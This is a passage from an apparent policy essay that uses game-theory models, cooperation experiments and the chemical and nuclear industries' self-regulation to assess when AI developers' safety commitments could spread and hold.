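Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the effect of each chip. Suppose the group's total is already within the range of possible thresholds. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10% of €15, or €1.50, to the player who adds it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so adding it pays. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75 to the player and no longer pays. Adding an expensive chip pays only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8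 chips.

The group's interest doesn't change at that line. With a range of 20 chips, the reduced risk from one more chip is still worth €7.50 to the ten players together. Uncertainty removes the individual's reason to contribute but not the group's, which turns the problem into a prisoners' dilemma.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its contributor | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
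|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The values in the second column leave out the €0.05 return. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. In the three treatments with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of avoiding disaster, and its chance was 7%.

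Pledges did not predict this collapse. The average pledge was 14.7 chips when the threshold was certain and slightly higher, at 15.8, when it was most uncertain, while actual contributions fell from 15.1 chips to 7.7.

Later work suggests that uncertainty doesn't always do this much damage. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play over ten rounds in groups of six. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed $119 on average, and 90% of them gave at least $120. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 contributed $101 on average, and 30% gave at least $120. But under that much uncertainty, the best total for the group was about $107 and pure self-interest would have produced about $11, so these players cooperated nearly as well as they could have.

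In another treatment, Hurlstone and colleagues narrowed the range to $108–$132 halfway through. Contributions rose in the later rounds, and 70% of groups reached $120. With only ten groups per treatment, the improvement from 30% to 70% could be due to chance.

In a field experiment with 256 Colombian fishers, participants kept cooperating on average when they faced a threshold (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020, *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*). According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, studies of unknown thresholds usually find less cooperation but disagree about whether knowing the odds helps. The 2014 experiment is therefore better evidence for why uncertainty weakens cooperation than for how much it will do so elsewhere.

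### Which AI safety practices could tip

The formula for τ offers a way to sort AI safety practices, though applying it to companies means extrapolating from experiments with students and tokens. The sorting depends heavily on α, the share of the benefit that reaches a company that doesn't take part.

Shared safety tests probably come closest to the tipping game. Each company that uses the same tests makes the results easier to compare and can help pay to maintain the tests. A company that stays out misses much of this benefit if customers or officials care about the comparison. A common test may also suit some companies badly, which corresponds to the extra cost d.

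Incident reporting could be either kind of game, depending on who sees the reports. If only companies that report their own accidents and near misses can read the others' reports, a company that stays silent learns nothing from them. If the reports are public, it learns as much as the others and avoids the embarrassment of disclosing its failures. That embarrassment may shrink as more companies report, because the first to do so looks worse than its silent rivals and the sixth does not. Limiting access to companies that report would make the system easier to tip, but it would keep useful safety information from everybody else.

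Slowing development looks most like the prisoners' dilemma, because a company that keeps going at full speed still benefits from any reduction in risk and can win customers from the others. Early partial success could also lead companies into the trap that caught half of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, because companies that had managed some voluntary restraint might see little need for a cruder rule that was easier to enforce.

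### Why the division isn't clean

Shared tests have their own free-rider problem, since someone must pay to develop them before anyone can use them. Companies may also agree more readily on easy tests than on demanding ones, in which case the tests that reach the tipping point for wide adoption might do little for safety.

Slowing down isn't always a dilemma. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) shows how the same decision can produce different games. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A developer that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both.

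If two projects cause twice the damage of one and r is 0.75, the developers face a prisoners' dilemma. Each gains 0.25 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with −0.5 instead of 0. If r is 1.5, neither wants to start, even if the other doesn't.

Restraint becomes a tipping game if r is still 1.5 but a second project adds no further danger, perhaps because such projects either always end in disaster or never do. Each developer then does better by holding back only if the other also holds back. If one developer holds back, the other gets 0 by holding back too and −0.5 by starting. If one starts, the other gets −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by starting. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about how risks combine.

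Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of a race between two profit-seeking firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, each firm gains by racing even if the other would slow down. At intermediate risk, two outcomes are stable: both race, or both keep to the pace of safety research. At high risk, it is no longer stable for both to race forever, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

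The boundaries between these cases depend on how quickly safety research advances. In one example, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and the intermediate zone covers hazard rates from 0.5 to 1 in the model's units. At 90% of the maximum speed, with the same profits, the zone runs from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research therefore reduces the need for a slowdown and makes one easier to sustain.

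Secrecy has the opposite effect. If a firm can hide a new model until release, it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, a slowdown may hold only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Firms may tip more easily into giving evaluators access than into slowing down, and that access could help make a slowdown possible.

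People's reactions to one another can also blur the division. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race where the unsafe option brought faster progress, higher immediate payoffs and a growing risk of a private setback. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and tended to choose it when they were behind. If companies respond similarly, one company's restraint could encourage another's even where the payoffs alone would not. However, the setbacks in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game is a weak guide to dangers that all companies share.

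Both mathematical models also assume that developers agree about the risk, but real companies may disagree. A company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see little reason to slow down, while a more worried rival may do so if others do. Better evidence about the danger could matter as much as the number of companies that have already signed.

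## How large a coalition can hold, with and without penalties

A prisoners' dilemma has no tipping point, but some of the companies in it may still keep an agreement to hold back. Economists worked out how many while studying cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to sell less so that prices rise. A firm outside the cartel also gets the higher price but can sell as much as it likes, so it earns more than the members do.

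d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues showed in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983) that a cartel can be stable in an industry with few firms, meaning that no firm gains by leaving or joining it. A firm that leaves can sell more, but its departure lowers the price, and in a small industry the lower price can cost it more than the extra sales bring in. In an industry of very many small firms, one departure has no noticeable effect on the price, so every member gains by leaving and no cartel is stable.

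In the worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With six firms, each member of a three-firm cartel makes a profit of 0.133 in the example's units, and each outsider makes 0.142. A member's profit would fall to 0.132 if it left, because the price would drop, and an outsider's would fall to 0.141 if it joined.

### Why three companies can hold and four cannot

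The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose restraint costs a company 5 units and gives 2 units to each of six companies, including itself. These are the payoffs in Barrett and Dannenberg's dilemma, but with six players instead of five and without the fixed 5 tokens per round.

| Companies holding back | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
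| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | – |

A group needs at least three members for its members to gain. If one of the three leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver's payoff drops from 1 to 0. All three therefore stay. No outsider joins, because each gets 6 outside the group and would get 3 as a fourth member.

With four members, each company gets 3. If one leaves, the remaining three still gain by holding back, so they continue and the leaver gets 6. One company will therefore leave. Leaving a larger group also gains a company 3, raising its payoff from 5 to 8 in a group of five and from 7 to 10 in a group of six.

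More signatories make an agreement more valuable, but they also make each member dispensable. The six companies couldn't credibly deter departures by threatening to abandon the whole agreement, because once one had left, the other five would get 5 each by continuing and nothing by carrying out the threat.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the general rule for this kind of dilemma. If restraint costs c and each participant adds d to every other participant's payoff, the stable number of participants is the smallest whole number above c/d. Here c/d is 5/2, so the stable number is three. Barrett also models the dilemma repeating indefinitely, with participants able to punish anyone who defects, but only through punishments they would never agree to call off. With these payoffs, full cooperation then holds in an industry of up to three companies, but not in one of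 six.

In this model, the agreements that every company keeps are the ones that achieve least. If restraint cost 11 instead of 5, the stable number would rise to six, because even five companies would lose by holding back. All six could then keep the agreement, but each would gain only 1, compared with 7 at a cost of 5.

The stable coalition size of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. If restraint still cost 5 but gave each company 3, two companies would be enough. A chapter on environmental treaties published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes an early model of Barrett's in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. The stable number is again three, and the treaty achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. *Self-Enforcing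 International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes more generally that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Unlike countries, companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, and such a contract could keep all six companies in the coalition. But Barrett limits this to cases where cooperation between firms is legal. Many countries ban cartels, and an agreement among competitors to release fewer products might look like one.

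### Rules that bind nobody until enough have joined

The calculation doesn't determine which three companies hold back, and each would rather be one of the three that get 6. It also assumes that three companies somehow start holding back together, although the first to do so alone would lose 3.

A minimum-participation rule removes the second problem, because the commitment binds nobody until a set number have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had one, based partly on countries' shares of emissions. With a minimum of three, a company in the example can join without risking a loss.

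A minimum of six would remove free riding as well. A company would get 7 by joining and 0 by refusing, because without it there would be no agreement. But if five companies joined and the sixth refused, the five would gain by lowering the minimum to five and going ahead. If the sixth expects this, it refuses. The rule therefore works only if companies can't easily rewrite it. It also gives every company a veto.

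*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) tested these rules with 160 students in groups of ten. Players decided whether to join an agreement to contribute to a shared benefit. Each contribution gave everyone in the group 3 experimental dollars and cost the contributor 7 in one version and about 15 in the others. The higher cost raised the smallest profitable group from three members to six.

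In two of the versions, members could join and then break their promise to contribute. Part of the higher cost then represented their payments to an enforcer, who had an 80% chance of catching a member that didn't contribute and fining it $6. The expected fine was therefore $4.80, more than the $4 a member gained by breaking the promise.

| Minimum to join | Could members break their promise? | Agreements formed | Members who kept it | Average contributors per trial |
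|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | No | 96% | – | 4.1 |
| 6 of 10 | No | 62% | – | 3.8 |
| 6 of 10 | Yes | 54% | 68% | 2.5 |
| 10 of 10 | Yes | 88% | 71% | 6.3 |

About 30% of members broke their promises even though they could expect to lose by doing so. When six had to join, these broken promises left the members who contributed with 7.67 on average, slightly less than the 8 they would have earned with no agreement. People who stayed out of the same agreements earned 21.06. A penalty just large enough to make breaking a promise unprofitable may therefore be too small to prevent it.

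Requiring all ten to join worked much better than requiring six, even though the costs were the same. McEvoy and colleagues point out that nobody could free ride by staying out when all ten were needed. Reaching the minimum also paid each member more, about 23 in an agreement of ten compared with about 11 in an agreement of six loyal members, which was only 3 more than with no agreement. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and students who risked a few dollars may be quicker to join than companies would be.

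Players saw one another's decisions as they were made. McEvoy's *Not It* analyzes the order of decisions in what appear to be the same sessions, using the two versions in which members couldn't break their promises. Players had 60 seconds to join or refuse. In theory, the first to decide should refuse, because that leaves the others to make up the minimum.

When an agreement needed three of the ten players to join, most of the early deciders joined, and the free riders tended to wait. When it needed six, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions refused. Of the agreements that formed with this higher requirement, 88% had exactly six members, and in 41% the last player to decide determined whether the agreement formed. Every failure happened because too many players had refused, although all ten would have gained from an agreement.

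McEvoy suggests that some players may have given up their own gains to stop others from free riding. But the version that required more players to join also had higher costs, so that requirement alone may not explain the change in behavior. In a small industry, an early public refusal by one large company could likewise leave its rivals to bear the cost, or convince them that the agreement isn't worth joining.

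### When one particular company can move the rest

The students and the six imaginary companies were interchangeable, so only their number mattered, but real companies affect one another to different degrees. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) studied how one actor's carelessness can undermine the precautions of others, and when a change by a few actors can lead everyone else to change too.

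Their main example is airline security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. By their account, terrorists had checked the bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. Nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London, because each airline assumed somebody had done so in Malta. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags carefully can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless airline.

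Heal and Kunreuther then imagine three airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 if a bomb destroyed its plane. For the two small airlines, 1 and 2, screening costs 85 a trip and removes a 10% chance that a bag they accepted themselves blows up their own plane. Screening would be worth 100 if no other airline's bags were dangerous, but each small airline also faces a 10% chance of a bomb from the other and a 30% chance of one from airline 3.

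A plane can be destroyed only once, so an airline's own screening makes a difference only if no transferred bag destroys the plane anyway. For airlines 1 and 2, the chance that no transferred bag does so is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, which lowers the value of screening from 100 to 63. Screening costs 85, so neither airline screens. If airline 3 begins to screen, the value rises to 90, and both of the others follow. If airline 1 begins instead, the value to airline 2 rises only to 70, so airline 2 still does not screen.

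Airline 3 is therefore the only one of the three that can tip the industry by itself. It won't start screening on its own initiative, because screening would cost it 200 and save it only 162. But if it did start, the combined cost of screening and expected losses would fall from 433 to 85 for each of the smaller airlines and from 352 to 200 for airline 3, so the smaller airlines could afford to pay it to start.

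A tipping set is a group whose change of behavior makes it worthwhile for everyone else to change too. Under Heal and Kunreuther's assumptions, the smallest tipping set consists of the actors whose behavior affects the others most, and it is also the cheapest group to pay to change. If those assumptions hold, anyone trying to spread a practice would do better to identify the companies that impose the most risk on the rest than to collect as many signatures as possible.

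This kind of tipping depends on a second bomb doing no further damage. If losses added up, airline 3's decision would not change the value of the other airlines' screening. The AI industry might meet this condition if one serious accident would lead governments to restrict every developer. A company would then gain little from being careful while a reckless rival could still cause the accident. Published safety research is different, because a company that can use its rivals' results has less reason to do its own. Heal and Kunreuther find that investments with this kind of spillover can't tip.

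An actor that can start a change may also be able to reverse it. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) give an example with ten players, in which each player who uses a new practice gets a payoff of 1 for every other player who uses it. The old practice pays 0.91 to player 1, 1.82 to player 2, and so on up to 9.10 to player 10. If player 10 switches to the new practice, player 1 gains by following, then player 2 does, and so on until all ten have switched.

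But player 10 now gets 9 instead of 9.10. If it returns to the old practice, player 9 is left with eight others and gets 8, less than the 8.19 it could get by returning too. Player 9 then goes back, and the rest follow in turn. Customers or officials who push a reluctant but influential company into a safety practice may therefore have to keep pushing, or risk losing the companies that followed it.

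### Pledges and penalties in an AI race

Penalties for broken promises, like payments and pressure, can change what a company gains by taking part. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes such penalties in a model of an AI race. Two developers compete for a large prize over about a hundred rounds. Safe work costs 1 a round. Unsafe work costs nothing and is s times as fast (s is usually 1.5), but a developer that works unsafely loses everything with probability p.

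Whether unsafe work pays depends on s and p. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. As a pair, they therefore do better to work safely if (1 − p)s is less than 1, or:

p > 1 − 1/s

An individual developer compares its prospects against different rivals. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for an average of a quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for an average of three quarters. It also gets there s times as fast, though it may lose everything. Safe work is the better choice only if 3(1 − p)s is less than 1, or:

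p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5), these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would do better if all worked safely, but unsafe work takes over. If unsafe work is twice as fast, the range is 50% to 83%.

In the model, 100 developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Before a race, both developers can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that breaks the pledge loses speed as a penalty. One that openly refuses to pledge faces no penalty, whatever it does.

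| Strategy | Pledges? | Behavior in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely if the rival pledges too, and penalizes a rival that breaks the pledge |
| Non-enforcing pledger | Yes | Works safely if the rival pledges too, but never penalizes |
| Pledge-breaker | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Works unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | Works safely whatever the rival does |

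Han and colleagues first tried a penalty that cut the pledge-breaker's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the enforcer's by only 0.3. Open risk-takers dominated when the chance of disaster was low, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma range, and independent safe developers at higher risks. When the penalty slowed the enforcer as much as the pledge-breaker, some pledge-breakers survived and there was more unsafe work in the dilemma range.

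The pledge also helped by excluding free riders. Enforcers worked unsafely against any rival that refused to pledge, so that rival gained nothing from the enforcers' restraint, as in the tipping game.

Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with a penalty for all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had pledged. When that penalty was effective and put little burden on the developer imposing it, it suppressed risk-taking even at low risks, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. When the burden was heavy, much of the unsafe work in the dilemma range continued. Results were similar when an outside institution, rather than the rival, imposed the penalties. The institution's penalty was less effective in the dilemma range when it slowed pledge-breakers by only 0.5, which left them as fast as a safe developer.

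Without pledges or penalties, unsafe work prevails throughout the dilemma range. A pledge without a penalty would do little to change this. A developer that broke its pledge would win the whole prize from a rival that kept its own, just as an unsafe developer does from a safe one, so the upper limit of the range would still be 78%. Above that limit, developers work safely without any pledge.

### How closely the model fits real pledges

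Most of AI companies' public pledges carry no penalty. The model's penalty would be hard to reproduce, since a developer has no obvious way to cut a rival's speed by two thirds. It could withhold shared research or publicize the broken promise, and Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's reputation might serve as a penalty.

Penalties also require someone to detect violations, which is easy in the model but hard at real companies unless they let outside evaluators in.

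California's Senate Bill 53 is closer to the version with an institution, except that a large developer can't avoid the duty by refusing to pledge. It can still avoid part of the duty by promising less.

A more serious limitation is that a disaster in the model wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but harms nobody else. Unsafe work therefore counts as the best outcome for society even when the chance of disaster is 30%. If an accident could hurt the public or other developers, safe work would be worth requiring at much lower risks, and the freedom to refuse a pledge would look less like an advantage.

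The model also predicts much safer behavior as the chance of disaster rises past the upper limit, but a higher risk made no difference in Han's later experiment with Fernández Domingos. The two games differ in their details, so the experiment isn't a direct test of the model.

Han and colleagues model only pledges between two developers and leave larger groups to future work. In a larger group, a member can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. A large enough penalty could remove the incentive to leave. In the six-company example, a company gains 3 by leaving a group of four, five or six, so any certain penalty above 3 would keep all six in the agreement once they had joined. It would not make them join, because the penalty applies only to companies that have signed.

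## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

After disasters in 1979 and 1984, two American industries began regulating themselves. Chemical manufacturers promised to run their plants more responsibly but imposed almost no penalties on members that fell short. Nuclear utilities inspected one another, and after a bad result a utility could lose money and its executives could lose their jobs.

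### A condition of membership

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had no connection with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

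Canada's chemical industry launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association approved it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. This risked losing members, because companies can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as dangerous or untrustworthy.

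Every member had adopted Responsible Care because membership required it. They produced most of the industry's output but were a small minority of its companies, numbering 130 of about 1,500 in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The program's six codes covered more than a hundred management practices. They told companies which procedures to set up but not what results to achieve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

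Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

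### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox tested the program using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database of the chemicals that American plants release. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

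Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members, and membership did not help them catch up. After 1990, the yearly rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have influenced non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined.

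Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left in those years, so this test had limited power to detect a difference.

Slow progress among Responsible Care members might not have been the program's fault, since companies that expected trouble cutting their pollution might have joined to get advice. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at the pressures on a company's other plants. If officials in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Changes at such plants are better evidence of what membership does, provided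 that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one plant to the other.

The two economists studied a sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee, which they used as a proxy for pollution per unit of output. By several of their estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's usual improvement. They later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

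The program may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own property and makes the news, while routine emissions seldom do either, which would have given members their own reasons to follow the safety codes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a similar split in research on voluntary environmental programs generally, where economists firmly disagree about whether the programs cut pollution.

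### Who joins when nobody checks

When a pledge involves no checks, the least safe companies may gain the most from signing it, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose insurers can't see how safely each company works, so they assume that every signatory has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. A company whose real chance is 5% gains by signing because it looks safer than it is, while one whose real chance is 0.5% gains nothing from being treated as average.

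Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on a comparison of four trade association programs that he and Nash published in 2003. He lists adverse selection as one of three threats to self-regulation, alongside free riding and moral hazard, which here means joining and then making less effort. King and Lenox add that a shared code can act as a smoke screen, because separate responses to public pressure would have helped outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones.

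The evidence that Responsible Care attracted polluters is weaker than it first appears. Most companies that were members in 1990 had presumably joined the association before it adopted the program, so their pollution is little evidence of whom the program attracted. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they also polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, though the pattern was weaker.

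Adverse selection didn't make the program unravel. Membership grew, and King and Lenox found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving to avoid being associated with dirtier ones. Companies have little reason to abandon a commitment that is easy to keep, so stable membership is poor evidence that the commitment works.

The industry later added outside checks. By October 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, all participants had to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners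 or the threat of regulation.

Certification makes a false claim harder to sustain and lets careful companies prove that they are careful. But auditors can hold a company only to what the program requires. Under the original codes, which set no emission levels, an honest auditor could have approved a company whose pollution was rising. The pollution studies cover only 2001 and earlier, when the pledge had no checks, so they can't show how well the certified program works.

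### Early and late joiners

Companies that join a voluntary program late may also do less than those that join at the start. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied the Climate Challenge, an agreement between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Each utility chose its own target and could leave at any time, and the program had no penalties.

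Of the 132 large utilities in the study, 62 signed the voluntary agreement at a ceremony in March 1995 attended by Vice President Al Gore, 21 signed over the next few years, and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, and then used those estimates to explain its later emissions per unit of electricity. Participants as a whole cut emissions no more than non-participants. Early joiners cut them significantly more than utilities that stayed out, but late joiners did not.

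The size of the effect is uncertain. The study reports a 14.1% reduction for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants, but it also estimates that joining early would have lowered an average utility's emissions from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. That 70% fall is implausibly large for five years. With only 21 late joiners, the study could also have missed a modest improvement among them.

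Early and late joiners had different reasons for signing. Early joiners tended to be prominent companies in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they had already spent more on pollution controls. They hoped to head off regulation and get credit for cuts they had begun. Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined.

By the time the late joiners signed, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Then, in October 1996, the Department of Energy announced that participants had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally. A utility could now avoid criticism by signing, and could reasonably believe that the program would look successful whatever it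 did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho note that late joiners behaved similarly in WasteWise, the government waste-reduction program examined in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005).

The same pressure that makes a practice expected can also lead companies to sign commitments without changing their behavior much, so signing can pass a tipping point even when the practice does not.

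### Inspection by peers

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe the appalling safety practices before the accident and how INPO helped change them.

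The utilities cooperated because every nuclear plant needed government permission and public tolerance, and one badly run plant could lose both for all of them. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry, including utilities with good safety records, from expanding for more than thirty years.

INPO's inspections were far more demanding than a signed self-assessment. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes the inspections as they stood around 2010. Teams of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant,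 watched its staff handle simulated emergencies, and graded it from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in private and told them every plant's grade. Grades ran from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that a plant had to shut down. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40% of plants received a 1, and INPO congratulated their executives in front of the other guests at dinner. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO kept the grades from the public, so outsiders couldn't use them to put pressure on a poorly run plant.

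Bad grades also cost utilities money because their shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, saw the grades and charged better-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its coverage. No utility ever left. In the AI race model of Han and colleagues, a developer could avoid every penalty by refusing to pledge, an option the insurer denied to nuclear utilities.

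The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, backed this self-regulation. King and Lenox report that Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO met the agency four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

Peer pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner, Philadelphia Electric, was determined to ignore it. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met the company, without getting a satisfactory response. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, but only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered the plant to shut down and an INPO panel had condemned the company's recovery plan.

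The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appears to have made nuclear power safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and the industry cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its 1980s level. But every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they can for Responsible Care. Stricter regulation after Three Mile Island could also account for some of the improvement.

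### What frontier AI shares with each industry

A shared reputation alone can't explain why nuclear utilities policed themselves more effectively than chemical companies, because both industries had one to protect. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were trying to repair their public image, which an industry can do by changing perceptions instead of conduct. A shared reputation also lets companies free ride on the efforts of others.

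| Condition | Chemicals, before outside checks | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were members | 26 utilities | About ten |
| One company's disaster could harm the rest | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Who checked compliance | Each company itself | Inspectors and peers from other utilities | Mostly each company itself, with some outside evaluation |
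| Cost of failing | Almost none | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, possible shutdown | Mostly bad publicity |
| Competition | Strong | Limited | Strong |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, so it is practical to inspect all of them and hard for any one to escape notice. In most other respects it looks more like the chemical industry of the 1990s. Developers choose how much to promise in their safety frameworks, as chemical companies chose their own targets. California law allows penalties for large developers that break their frameworks, but they don't need a license to train a model the way a utility needs one to run a reactor.

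King and Lenox could expose the gap between chemical companies' pledges and their pollution because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No public database records how often AI models come close to causing serious harm, so researchers who score developers' compliance rely heavily on what the companies publish.

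The strongest objection to using INPO as a model is that nuclear utilities barely competed with one another. Most had their own territory and sold electricity at prices that regulators approved. A utility could let a neighbor's engineers spend two weeks inside its plant, and show them how to run a reactor more safely, without losing customers. An AI developer that let in a rival's engineers might reveal its training methods, and could lose its lead if it delayed a model to satisfy those engineers.

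An AI inspectorate could solve part of this problem by hiring its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from rival developers. It could pay industry salaries, as INPO did, to attract permanent staff who know as much as the people they inspect. It would also need to stay separate from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying against regulation, and one industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

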